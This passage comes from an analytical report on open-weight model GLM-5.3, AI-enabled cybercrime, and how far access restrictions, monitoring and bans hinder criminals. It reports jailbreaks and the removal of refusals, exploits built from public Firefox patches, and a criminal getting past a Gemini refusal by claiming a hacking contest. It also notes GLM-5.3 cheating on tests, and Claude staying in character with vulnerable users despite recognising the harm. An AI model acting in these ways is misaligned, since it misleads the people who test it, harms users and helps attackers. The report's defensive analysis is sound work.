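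Anthropic has a commercial reason to make GLM-5.3 look dangerous. Vonk points out that GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, and that Anthropic ends its post by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. Anthropic also uses the post to present Glasswing as a head start that worked. But a company gains little by exaggerating how close a free product comes to its own restricted one. CAISI has no model to sell, though it works for a government competing with China.

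Other testers also found a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute concluded on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Irregular, the security lab that had tested Kimi K3, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 multi-stage simulated attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions, and Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes some of its results as cheating. This behavior could make the model risky for attackers who need to stay unnoticed.

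### What defenders had left to find

The most useful evidence about the head start may be a session in which an Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 search a popular browser for flaws for a day. The researcher spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into a web page that reads files from a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

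Vonk doesn't name the browser. If its maker had been searching the code with Mythos Preview since the spring, the search left behind flaws that a similarly capable model could find in a day. That would be evidence against the hopeful view that defenders who search first can fix most of the flaws a given model can find.

Z.ai's own testing also suggests this. The company used GLM-5.3 to search real software and counted 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Some were about 40 years old. But Z.ai was counting its own product's successes and published the results at launch. The count doesn't show how many of the flaws Glasswing's members had already found and were waiting to fix, or how many of the 269 projects they had searched.

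### Taking off the safeguards

GLM-5.3 refuses when asked outright to attack a critical system. But Fasano and colleagues tried three simple ways around its safeguards in simulated tests and succeeded between 64% and 100% of the time. None of the attacks worked against Claude with its safeguards on.

The comparison partly reflects the difference between using a model through its provider and having its parameters. The approach with the 64% success rate needs only a misleading description of the task, which anyone can try on any model, and Claude refused it. The two more successful approaches need more control over the model than Anthropic gives its customers. Better refusal training might have lowered the 64% figure, but it would have done less to lower the other two, because anyone who has the parameters can keep working on the model.

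Anthropic also spent about $4,400 on rented computing to remove most of GLM-5.3's refusals, and estimates that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. The original model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests. Afterwards it refused between 2% and 12%, and answered science questions as well as before. Most criminals wouldn't have to pay for this work, since other people had put modified versions online within days of the release.

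Z.ai says it spent the two weeks before publication on safety evaluation and hardening, whereas Anthropic says the model was released "without meaningful safeguards". Vonk suggests both can be true, because users could remove whatever Z.ai added.

### Turning a repair into an attack

Benchmarks use flaws that somebody has already selected. In October, researchers at Epoch AI ran a test closer to a real attack (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). They tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit the patch gap, the period when a security fix is public but hasn't yet reached users.

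Firefox has a patch gap because its developer, Mozilla, adds security fixes to the browser's public source code before it ships the new version, as *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains. Mozilla describes the fixes as ordinary improvements and gives no details of the flaws. This protected users fairly well while few attackers had the skill and patience to pick the security fixes out of all the other changes.

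The researchers gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and all the information that was public on the day that version came out. They told it to look for fixes that hadn't yet shipped, then left it to work alone. It had to build a web page that would read a file from the computer of anyone who opened the page and send the file to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything.

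GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest successful attack took 12 hours.

GLM-5.3 needed more than a public fix to build a working attack. In one attempt, it found an upcoming repair to a memory bug and used the bug to read and change memory inside the browser, but Firefox's other protections still kept it from reaching the file. It diagnosed crashes, abandoned approaches that failed and added stages until the page worked. Against the most recent versions, every attack combined a flaw from a public fix with the same unpublished flaw, which got around the normal protections. So the six successes weren't independent, and without the unpublished flaw, the route that several of them used would have been closed.

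The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A criminal would also have to do some of this preparation, but only once. The attacks also went out of date quickly, because six versions came out in 40 days, or about one every seven days. A gang that always wanted an attack on the current version would pay roughly $1,000 a week, or a little over $50,000 a year, which is easily affordable for a ransomware gang but not for most teenagers.

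No provider, including Z.ai, intervened. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, but say nothing else distinguished them from real attackers. A criminal might therefore not need a private or modified copy of the model. An ordinary paid account with a company that hosts GLM-5.3 could be enough, at least until the company starts looking for this kind of use.

The same approach failed against Chrome, on which Epoch AI's researchers also spent about $100,000. They were looking for an attack on current releases. In Anthropic's test, GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, built a working chain of exploits for Chrome, but it started from a known bug. That work took eight hours, needed 20 minutes of human attention and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. The failure suggests that Chrome was a harder target for GLM-5.3, but Ament and colleagues warn against reading more into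 it, because better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Moonshot published a candidate, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November, five days after their article appeared.

### Can defenders close the gap?

Mozilla fixed the unpublished flaw in Firefox 159.0, released on 27 October. That should make later attacks of this kind harder, although an attacker who finds another such flaw could use it at the same point in the chain.

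Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, which may be too slow. For a rough calculation, suppose that fixes become public at random times during the week before a release, and that every user updates at once. An attacker who needs two days to build an exploit will have it ready before the release for five out of seven exploitable fixes. One who needs 12 hours will be in time for 13 out of 14. If the browser shipped daily, the slower attacker would always be too late, and the faster one would be in time for half. Real users don't all update at once, so the true exposure is longer.

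Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and moving them faster from test versions to the main one. They also advise against fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could chain them together, since the public code would then reveal most of an attack in one place. The first recommendation may be awkward for Mozilla, because outside programmers couldn't review the fixes while they were private.

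Keeping source code secret gives less protection than it used to. AI models are getting better at turning finished programs back into readable code, and Anthropic has shown that Mythos can find the fixes in Windows that way. Epoch AI's researchers haven't tried this with an open-weight model, but they expect the problem to get worse.

This creates a problem for differential access. Companies in Glasswing and Daybreak use restricted models to find and repair thousands of flaws, but each repair that becomes public before users install it gives someone with GLM-5.3 a clue to the flaw. Finding flaws faster therefore means publishing more clues. Chmura predicted in April that attackers would increasingly exploit known but unpatched flaws in widely used software, and the Firefox experiment shows how cheaply they could now do so. The experiment doesn't show that defenders should leave flaws alone,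 since GLM-5.3 can find some of them without any help. The researchers make no claim about whether open-weight models will favour attackers or defenders overall.

### From an exploit to a crime

Lambert uses the Firefox experiment to argue that an exploit is only one of several things a criminal needs. Somebody has to set up the page and get people to visit it. The criminal must then use the stolen files or log-ins before they stop working, turn them into money and avoid arrest.

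Criminals also have easier ways to get the same passwords and session tokens. Infostealers already collect them from people who install pirated games, and sellers give some of the data away. A criminal who can download it for free has little reason to spend $1,000 a week on a Firefox exploit. The exploit is worth the price when the target would never install a pirated game, such as an engineer at a bank.

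Saxe takes a different view of what holds criminals back. *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* describes a criminal economy with its own specialists, such as brokers who sell access to hacked networks, and argues that most of it has no single task as its bottleneck. A privately run model would then be most valuable as a helper across many tasks. One person could supervise a team of AI agents as they broke into a network, kept their access and spread through it, with no provider watching. If Saxe is right, exploit benchmarks measure the wrong skill, and the danger began in June with GLM-5.2.

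Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates had AI agents do nearly all the work of a large data theft, which is good evidence for Saxe's picture of how criminals use AI. But they used Claude, not an open-weight model. GLM-5.2 had stalled partway through the AI Security Institute's practice network, and GLM-5.3 failed in ten of Irregular's 13 scenarios. By the autumn, open-weight models could probably have handled many of the separate tasks, but Irregular's results suggest they would often have failed to complete a whole operation.

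### Black October

By 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's parameters, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*, relying on an article Lambert published that day). This is weaker evidence than it may seem that no such attacks happened, because investigators seldom learn which model an attacker used. If they identified and published the model in one serious case out of 20, there would be a 60% chance of seeing no attributions even after ten serious attacks with GLM-5.3. Five or six weeks is also a short time for criminals to learn a new tool and plan and carry out a large attack, and for the victim to discover it.

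Later that month, a rush of critical vulnerabilities was announced, which people soon called "Black October". Lambert names two. One was nicknamed PHP2Shell, after PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. The other affected GitLab, a platform on which companies store and develop their software. Reports of hacks also increased, and the people whom companies call in after a break-in were under strain. At the end of the month, Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, had a major security incident. Lambert gives it little weight because cryptocurrency firms were losing money to hackers long before these models existed.

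Researchers usually disclose a flaw to get people to install the repair, so a surge in disclosures could mean that defenders are making good use of restricted models. It could also mean that criminals have begun exploiting the flaws and their victims have worked out how. Lambert leans towards the more hopeful explanation. His best guess is that companies have put more people and money into repairing the internet, and he regards the strain on emergency teams as a sign that the system is working.

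Choosing between these explanations requires knowing who found each flaw, which model they used and whether anyone exploited the flaw before it was repaired. Those answers remain unclear for PHP2Shell and the GitLab flaw. It is also unclear whether any of the month's attackers relied on an open-weight model, a closed model or a stolen account. The timing doesn't help much. GLM-5.3 was about two months old, but closed models had also been improving all year, and many more defenders had access to them than in April.

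Discoveries continued into November. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) reports the 81 Firefox flaws and 948 exploits that give an attacker greater privileges on a Linux computer. The Firefox result is more informative, because Mythos Preview had already found several hundred flaws in the browser that spring and a newer model still found more. If Mozilla handles these flaws as it did in October, each repair will be visible in the source code for a while before users are safe.

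### Would an open Mythos have been manageable?

Lambert's claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April also challenged the people most worried about open-weight models. Lambert argued that they had in effect predicted that the current models would do unprecedented harm by crippling computer infrastructure, and that this prediction could prove wrong. According to Blanco, Lambert thought the absence of serious attacks attributed to GLM-5.3 weakened the case for banning open models.

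Critics replied that the AI safety community had never predicted a true disaster. Lambert checked, and some prominent people had. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said on 10 April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz imagined attackers with unknown flaws in essentially all software, and wrote, "It would be chaos." Anthropic was more careful, writing that the fallout "could be severe", but that is so vague that almost any bad outcome in the autumn would fit it.

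Wiblin and Mowshowitz were also talking about April, before defenders had made their repairs. GLM-5.3's release is stronger evidence against anyone who expected disaster as soon as criminals could download a comparable model, regardless of what defenders had done by then, than it is against them.

The criticism and Black October led Lambert to clarify what "fine" had meant. Lambert distinguished between technology companies having to work extra hard to keep people safe and public infrastructure going down. By 30 October, Lambert thought the first was plainly happening, but that the chaos had so far reached only people who run large digital products. Lambert also gave more credit to people in the safety community who had talked about a new era of instability instead of a catastrophe, and still saw open models as helping to balance attackers and defenders.

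The Firefox experiment gives that last point some support, because researchers using an open-weight model found the unpublished flaw and reported it to Mozilla. The distinction between hard work and failing infrastructure is harder to use as a test, because much crime falls between the two. A gang that used GLM-5.3 to empty a few hundred people's bank accounts would do real harm without taking down any infrastructure, and the victims' banks would probably never learn which model the gang had used.

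## What do exclusion, monitoring and bans cost criminals?

Losing access to the best models barely hinders a criminal if a free one can do the same job, so the value of exclusion depends on the crime. Monitoring and bans affect criminals who get access anyway. How much these measures hinder them depends on how soon the provider notices and how easily a banned criminal can return.

### Which crimes need the best models?

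Fraud depends least on access to the providers' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group, very likely in Cambodia, that advertised a dating and escort service to Indonesian men interested in golf and yachts. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist sent them to Telegram, where staff used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing them to pay for a series of "missions". Another group posed as lawyers who could recover money lost to earlier scams, and used ChatGPT mostly for translation. Many open-weight models can also translate and write flirtatious messages. OpenAI also doubts that AI-written text was the deciding factor, and thinks much of the dating scam's effect came from targeted advertisements.

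Anthropic found a larger fraud running on Claude. An app studio in China had built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with over 4,700 invented people. During two weeks in April 2026, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for these personas, which talked to at least 25,000 users. The studio hired real people for video calls, which Claude couldn't make, and used a small model from another company to suggest replies for these workers to send. Claude may have been more engaging than a cheaper model, but the studio could have found a substitute, because erotic role-play is one of the most common uses of uncensored models.

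Faking a voice or a face takes different software from hacking. Ciancaglini and Sancho found that deepfake tools had become very cheap by the end of 2025 and that some were free. Criminals use them to pose as chief executives ordering a payment, or as job applicants who want access to a company's systems. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes forum advertisements for voice bots that make fraudulent phone calls, though the security firm did not test the bots. Restricting hacking models does not keep criminals from using any of these tools. Filters on ordinary chatbots might help a little, since the Cambodian scammers in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) used the company's models to make pictures of forged passports and legal notices.

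Hackers who misuse Claude most often do so to write malware. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them used AI to write malware or otherwise prepare an attack, according to Aesop Academy (2026).

A much weaker model is enough for some of this work. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that Russian state hackers were using malware that used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model, to write commands for collecting a victim's documents. At four bits per parameter, that model takes up about 16 gigabytes, so a gang could run it on one good graphics card. A better model saves more labour. Another group of Russian spies, using models that Anthropic sells to the public, had AI agents check whether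 security products were detecting their malware and rewrite it until none did.

The quality of the model probably matters more when AI agents run a whole break-in. With Claude's help, one suspected ShinyHunters affiliate went from a stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Free software such as PentAGI now provides much of what is needed to direct agents. But open-weight models still seemed unreliable over a whole operation, so a gang that lost access to Claude this autumn would probably have had to do more by hand. That might have slowed the gang without stopping it. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins it studied.

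Restricted models should matter most for finding unknown flaws, but attackers have had some success at this with ordinary models. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking political activist used Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program that runs many websites, and broke into at least four sites with it. A Chinese-speaking espionage group that included two undergraduates used agents to examine network equipment and collected more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a month. These targets were probably easier than an up-to-date browser, where the strongest models have the clearest advantage.

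At least one criminal has tried hard to get a model that wasn't on sale. A Russian-speaking extortionist who used to rob hotel-booking and financial companies tricked an AI supplier's automated test system into handing over its API keys, then tried similar methods on about 30 AI companies in four days. According to Anthropic, the attacker was trying to reach a pre-release version of Claude and tried more than a dozen routes, all of which failed. But the stolen keys worked on ordinary models, and the attacker used them to keep breaking into other companies.

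### Google's criminal zero-day case

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described the first zero-day exploit (one for a previously unknown flaw) that it believed attackers had developed with AI. Well-known criminals had worked together to plan attacks on many targets at once. Their exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source, web-based tool for managing computers. Google told the tool's developer about the flaw and thinks it may have stopped the criminals before they used the exploit.

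Google bases its belief that they used AI partly on the style of the code. The script had a neat textbook layout, detailed help menus and an unusual number of explanatory notes. It also had an invented severity score. Security specialists normally assign such scores once they know about a flaw, and this flaw was still secret.

These details are good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a chatbot to write the code. Google has high confidence that AI helped with both, and it bases its argument about the discovery on the kind of flaw. The tool's developer had written in an exception that contradicted the program's own rule about two-factor authentication. Automatic testing tools tend to miss such mistakes because nothing crashes. A language model can compare what the code does with what its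 author seems to have intended, but so can an experienced human reviewer.

Google does not believe that the criminals used Gemini, but gives no separate reason for ruling it out. It could have searched its records for the code, but does not say that it did. Google also has an interest in concluding that the criminals used someone else's model.

Nobody has publicly identified the model, so it is unclear whether any access control failed. If the criminals used a subscription, the provider's refusals and monitoring failed to stop them, but if they ran an open-weight model, they faced no provider controls. They are unlikely to have used Claude Mythos Preview, since Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Mythos models in that period. It is also unclear how much the users had to help the model.

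The exploit worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password, which made it less powerful than "unknown flaw" may suggest. But criminals can get such logins from infostealers, and a flaw that makes stolen passwords more useful could be very valuable to a gang.

### What providers notice, and when

Some of the best leads come from outside the AI company. OpenAI began investigating the second Cambodian network after a tip from WhatsApp, where the scammers were contacting their targets. Google found the criminal exploit by studying the attackers' tools rather than their chatbot prompts.

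Outside leads matter because a conversation can look innocent on its own. The dating studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and nothing in a single exchange showed that the customer believed the persona was human. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character, including in cases where users had disclosed a serious illness.

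Criminals sometimes identify themselves. Workers in the first Cambodian group told ChatGPT that they worked in scams, and at least one gave "scammer" as their occupation when asking for tax advice.

By the time providers acted, much of the harm had usually happened:

| Operation | Provider | Activity before the provider stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Dating apps with AI personas | Anthropic | Conversations with at least 25,000 people in two weeks |
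| Political activist using stolen keys | Anthropic | A month of attacks, with access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Anthropic | Theft of more than a terabyte from one technology company, among other break-ins |
| Dating and escort service | OpenAI | Possibly hundreds of victims a month |
| Investment, romance and police scams | OpenAI | Possibly hundreds of targets |

OpenAI took its figures from the scammers' own messages and couldn't verify them. Some were in progress reports for supervisors, which gave staff a reason to exaggerate. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so they may involve more harm than the typical case that leads to a ban.

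The 832 banned accounts are a broader sample, but still only some of Anthropic's bans. Aesop Academy reports that the share of medium- and high-risk attackers rose from 33% to 56% over the year. The use of AI for phishing fell by 8.6%, while its use to look for accounts inside systems already breached rose by 8.9%. Criminals may have become more ambitious, but any provider's ban figures could also change because detection improved or phishers moved to other models.

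Choosing which accounts to investigate first is also becoming harder. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) questions the assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication or range of techniques shows how dangerous they are. AI can now supply much of the skill that investigators used to look for.

### How much a ban costs

After a ban, a criminal has to spend time and money to get back in. Suppose a gang loses one working day each time a provider bans it. The gang loses about 5% of its working time if the provider takes three weeks to notice it, and half if the provider takes one day. Faster detection can therefore matter more than a stricter sign-up process, if the gang has no spare account ready. Detection within a day would still have been too late for the victim whose cloud systems were compromised in three hours.

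Providers seldom publish what happened after a ban, but some banned users return. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a likely Russian influence operation that came back to ChatGPT. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Most gangs can't maintain thousands of accounts, but they can buy access from a relay that does. OpenAI tried to make it harder for the second Cambodian network to return, but has not published evidence of how well this worked.

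Malware makers have prepared for bans too. PromptSpy, which spies on Android phones, uses a small Gemini model to read the screen and decide where to tap. Its operators can send it a new API key without reinstalling it, so revoking the old key may not disable it for long. QuietVault, which steals programmers' credentials, searches for more secrets with AI tools already installed on the victim's computer. Ciancaglini and Sancho think changing keys would only make providers look harder for suspicious requests. They also expect few criminals to bother with this kind of malware, because a model may write different code for each infected machine and some of it won't run.

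Refusals also slow criminals down, though sometimes by very little. A hacker whom Google links to China asked Gemini to find flaws in a system the hacker had broken into, and Gemini refused. The hacker then said the task was part of a hacking competition, received useful advice, and used the same excuse in many later requests.

Monitoring can do criminals longer-lasting harm by exposing their operations. An Iranian state group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key. Google used this information to disrupt the group's wider campaign, which did far more damage than closing an account would have. Hackers who run a model on their own computer can make the same mistake without anyone seeing it.

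### From stolen keys to named defendants

Microsoft has tried to make misuse riskier by taking the people behind it to court. In July 2024 it discovered that a group it calls Storm-2139 was using API keys stolen from Microsoft customers to reach the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. The group had software for getting around the service's filters. Some members built the tools, others sold access, and their customers made harmful images, including fake sexual pictures of celebrities.

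That December, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia, and the court allowed it to seize a website central to the business. The seizure turned members against each other. They speculated in chat channels about whom Microsoft had identified, and some published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Others emailed those lawyers to blame fellow members.

In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It was preparing to refer the case to American and foreign police.

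Seven months after discovering the thefts, Microsoft had seized a website and identified several people but had announced no arrests. An American court order is also hard to enforce against someone in Iran. Still, Storm-2139's members lost more than they would have from a ban. Cancelling the stolen keys mainly inconvenienced the customers who owned them, whereas the lawsuit took away some of the thieves' infrastructure and anonymity and damaged their trust in one another. Few gangs will face anything similar, because a lawsuit takes investigators and lawyers months of work.

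The case also shows that people will steal access to a filtered product even when unfiltered ones exist. Storm-2139's customers could have made sexual images with an open-weight image model on their own computers. They may have wanted better images or found it easier to pay somebody else.

### What criminals tell each other

Criminals' posts give some idea of which obstacles bother them. Sophos' researchers found great interest in AI but a shortage of skill on underground forums and Telegram channels. Members ask for help with basic set-up and trade advice on jailbreaks. Since January 2026, the researchers have seen more offers to hire or work with people who can use AI for crime. Recruiters who already looked for programmers and con artists now advertise for prompt engineers.

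Criminals who are short of money also struggle to get access. Two sellers with no track record on the forums quickly attracted interest when they offered API keys and cheap use of several models. Buyers would have less reason to trust a stranger if they could easily open a reliable account of their own.

These posts are evidence that criminals have some difficulty getting access and expertise, but not that safeguards cause most of it, because honest companies also find AI confusing and hire people to make it work. The complaints that Sophos describes are more about jobs than about bans. People who write malware or scripts to order fear that customers will stop needing them, which suggests that AI companies have not made their models useless for crime. Other posters dismiss AI and advise members to rely on their own abilities.

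Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April drew a similar mix of doubt and speculation. Some established forum members didn't believe the company's description of what the model could do, so at least a few criminals didn't feel they were missing much.

Forum posts are a poor guide to the most capable criminals, though, because some may be experimenting without posting, as Sophos points out.

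### Where excluded criminals go

The clearest example of displacement comes from a user linked to Chinese law enforcement, who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later had it edit progress reports on similar work, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT and that the wider effort used Chinese models running on its own machines. OpenAI learned this only because the user came back with the reports.

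Criminals who lose access to one model can switch to another, and many already use more than one. In 2025, OpenAI found that the people it banned were mostly adding AI to methods they already had, so they could fall back on those if they lost an account. Local tools are also easy to find. In April 2026 a forum member recommended Metatron, a free program that looks for vulnerabilities and suggests exploits using a model on the user's own computer.

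Yet serious criminals kept using closed models. ShinyHunters' suspected affiliates and the hotel extortionist stole keys for access, even though they risked bans and exposure and could have downloaded a model instead. They presumably thought the better model, or the free computing that came with the keys, was worth those risks. This is evidence that closed models still gave them something useful, and that the providers' controls had not made using those models difficult or risky enough to deter them.

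A scammer who needs translations loses little by switching to an unmonitored model, so a ban may only interrupt them briefly. The same switch can leave a gang that relies on agents to run intrusions with more failed attempts and more work to do by hand. Bans are therefore more worthwhile against intrusions than against fraud, but the benefit will shrink as open-weight models become more reliable over long tasks.

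When criminals switch to models they run themselves, victims also lose the warnings a provider can give. Anthropic contacted organisations that ShinyHunters' affiliates had attacked and helped them deal with the damage. If the attackers had used GLM-5.3 on their own hardware, the victims would have had to discover the attacks some other way.

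## What did defenders do with their head start?

Defenders with access to Claude Mythos Preview had about 143 days before criminals could download a comparable model. They found well over 100,000 flaws in that time. Nobody has a full count of how many they repaired, but the available figures show that they repaired far fewer than they found.

### What they found and fixed

By 22 May, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners in Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that the partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, more than 33,000 of them high or critical. The figures come from a survey of some of the partners, and fewer than half of those surveyed disclosed how many flaws they had patched.

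A few partners have visibly fixed many flaws. Anthropic reported in May that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. One release from the security firm Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. These companies employ the people who maintain the code and can release fixes without waiting for anyone else.

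For open-source software, Anthropic did most of the searching itself and left the repairs to the projects' maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Its models produce a list of candidate flaws. An outside security firm then tries to reproduce each one, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the maintainers. Anthropic also sends some findings without this review, for example when maintainers ask for them. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a dashboard, which gave these figures on 2 November:

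| Stage | Flaws | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | 100% |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 17% |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 16% |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 | 13% |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 10% |
| Patched | 629 | 1.7% |
| Installed by users | Unknown | Unknown |

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security firm VulnCheck, gives a much lower number of repairs. It counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger that Anthropic publishes alongside the dashboard. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) noted a similar mismatch in September, when the dashboard listed 421 repairs and the ledger 202. Anthropic doesn't seem to have explained the difference. On either count, maintainers have patched fewer than one in eight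 of the flaws reported to them.

The 217 fixed flaws in the ledger come only from Anthropic's own searches of open-source software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) treats them as the result of the whole project, but Mozilla alone fixed more flaws than that in one version of Firefox.

The counts of serious flaws are probably too high. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. Anthropic's outside firms confirm 94.2% of the flaws they review, but that figure includes duplicates and real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix.

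The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had a worse experience. Of 34 published reports from Anthropic, he rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. VulnCheck uses this to question the 94.2% figure. However, it also links the reports to OSS Scanner, a free scanning service Anthropic launched in October that sends findings no human has reviewed. If the reports came from that service, they aren't evidence about the outside firms' judgement, though they do show how much checking is left to maintainers.

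Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so the ledger's roughly 1,650 duplicates mostly reflect poor record-keeping. VulnCheck also takes them as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them, but the 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched before Anthropic reported them are better evidence for that.

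The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) thought there was "something fishy about the data". Anthropic's ledger partly addresses his concern by listing a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, so outsiders can later check that Anthropic hasn't changed the details. But until Anthropic publishes those details, outsiders can't tell whether a reported flaw is real.

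OpenAI doesn't seem to have published comparable totals for Trusted Access for Cyber. Individual successes, such as the 81 Firefox flaws found with AI's help, don't show how much OpenAI's vetted customers have fixed.

### How long repairs took

In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious open-source flaw at two weeks. That average presumably covers only flaws that had already been patched, 75 of the 530 serious ones Anthropic had reported by then, so it would leave out the slow repairs still unfinished.

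A rougher estimate from the ledger makes repairs look slower. By late August, the ledger listed about 2,300 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Even if all 629 patches on the November dashboard were for those flaws, maintainers had fixed only 27% of them after nearly ten weeks. At that rate, fixing half would take about five months. It would probably take longer, because some of the patches must have been for flaws reported later. But if many of the 2,300 were duplicates, repairs went faster than this estimate suggests.

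Open-weight models trail the best closed models at hacking by about four to seven months, and GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview in 4.7 months. If maintainers need five months to fix half of the flaws reported to them, about half will still be unfixed when criminals can download a model that can find them. That repair rate is close to the slower of the two in the invented example of 1,000 flaws.

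Most candidate vulnerabilities had not reached a maintainer. Anthropic had 23,019 in May. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and Anthropic had sent about 3,200 directly to maintainers, so more than 10,000 of May's candidates had waited over five months. Some are surely false alarms, and Anthropic prioritizes the most serious. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) attributes the delay to a shortage of people to check the findings.

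Users must then install the patches, a step Anthropic doesn't measure. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that, according to Moody's, exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch. If that is how long organisations take to install a fix, then a patch that takes two weeks to develop isn't in place for three and a half months. That would have left defenders little more than a month to find, check and report the flaw before GLM-5.3 arrived.

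The delay matters less if attackers ignore most of these flaws. VulnCheck has linked 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knows of attacks using only two of them. Todd reports a similar pattern for AI-discovered flaws in general. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 by mid-2026, roughly the usual rate for any flaw. Attackers prefer flaws they can easily reach and make money from.

These low rates are a reason to worry less about the backlog, but also to doubt that repairing thousands of flaws prevents many attacks. If attackers use about one flaw in a hundred, fixing that one helps a defender more than fixing fifty of the others. The rates come mostly from months when few criminals had a model as capable as Mythos Preview, and they could rise if exploits become easier to make.

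### Who was left out

Project Glasswing began with a dozen large technology companies as launch partners and about 40 other organisations. Tech Brew reported in April that the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, did not have access. This mattered because CISA advises the power companies, water utilities and local governments that are least able to protect themselves.

Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, which IT-Online reports were based in more than 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. These requirements make leaks less likely, but the organisations most likely to fail them are those with poor security, which need the most help.

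Smaller defenders had to wait much longer. On 21 August, about a week before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's parameters, Anthropic let companies with an Enterprise plan use Mythos 5 to scan their own code. Regional hospitals, municipal utilities, small security firms and individual researchers could not apply for direct access to a Mythos model until October. By then criminals could download GLM-5.3, so those defenders had no head start of their own, although they benefited whenever a larger company repaired software they used.

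Most volunteer maintainers didn't have access to the model, but they received the reports it produced. By May, some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

OpenAI admitted a broader group from the start, including independent professionals. But OpenAI and Anthropic still decide which defenders can use the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that this access has become a commercial advantage. A small security firm without access may lose customers to a rival that has it, even if the small firm has better staff.

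### Access without staff or money

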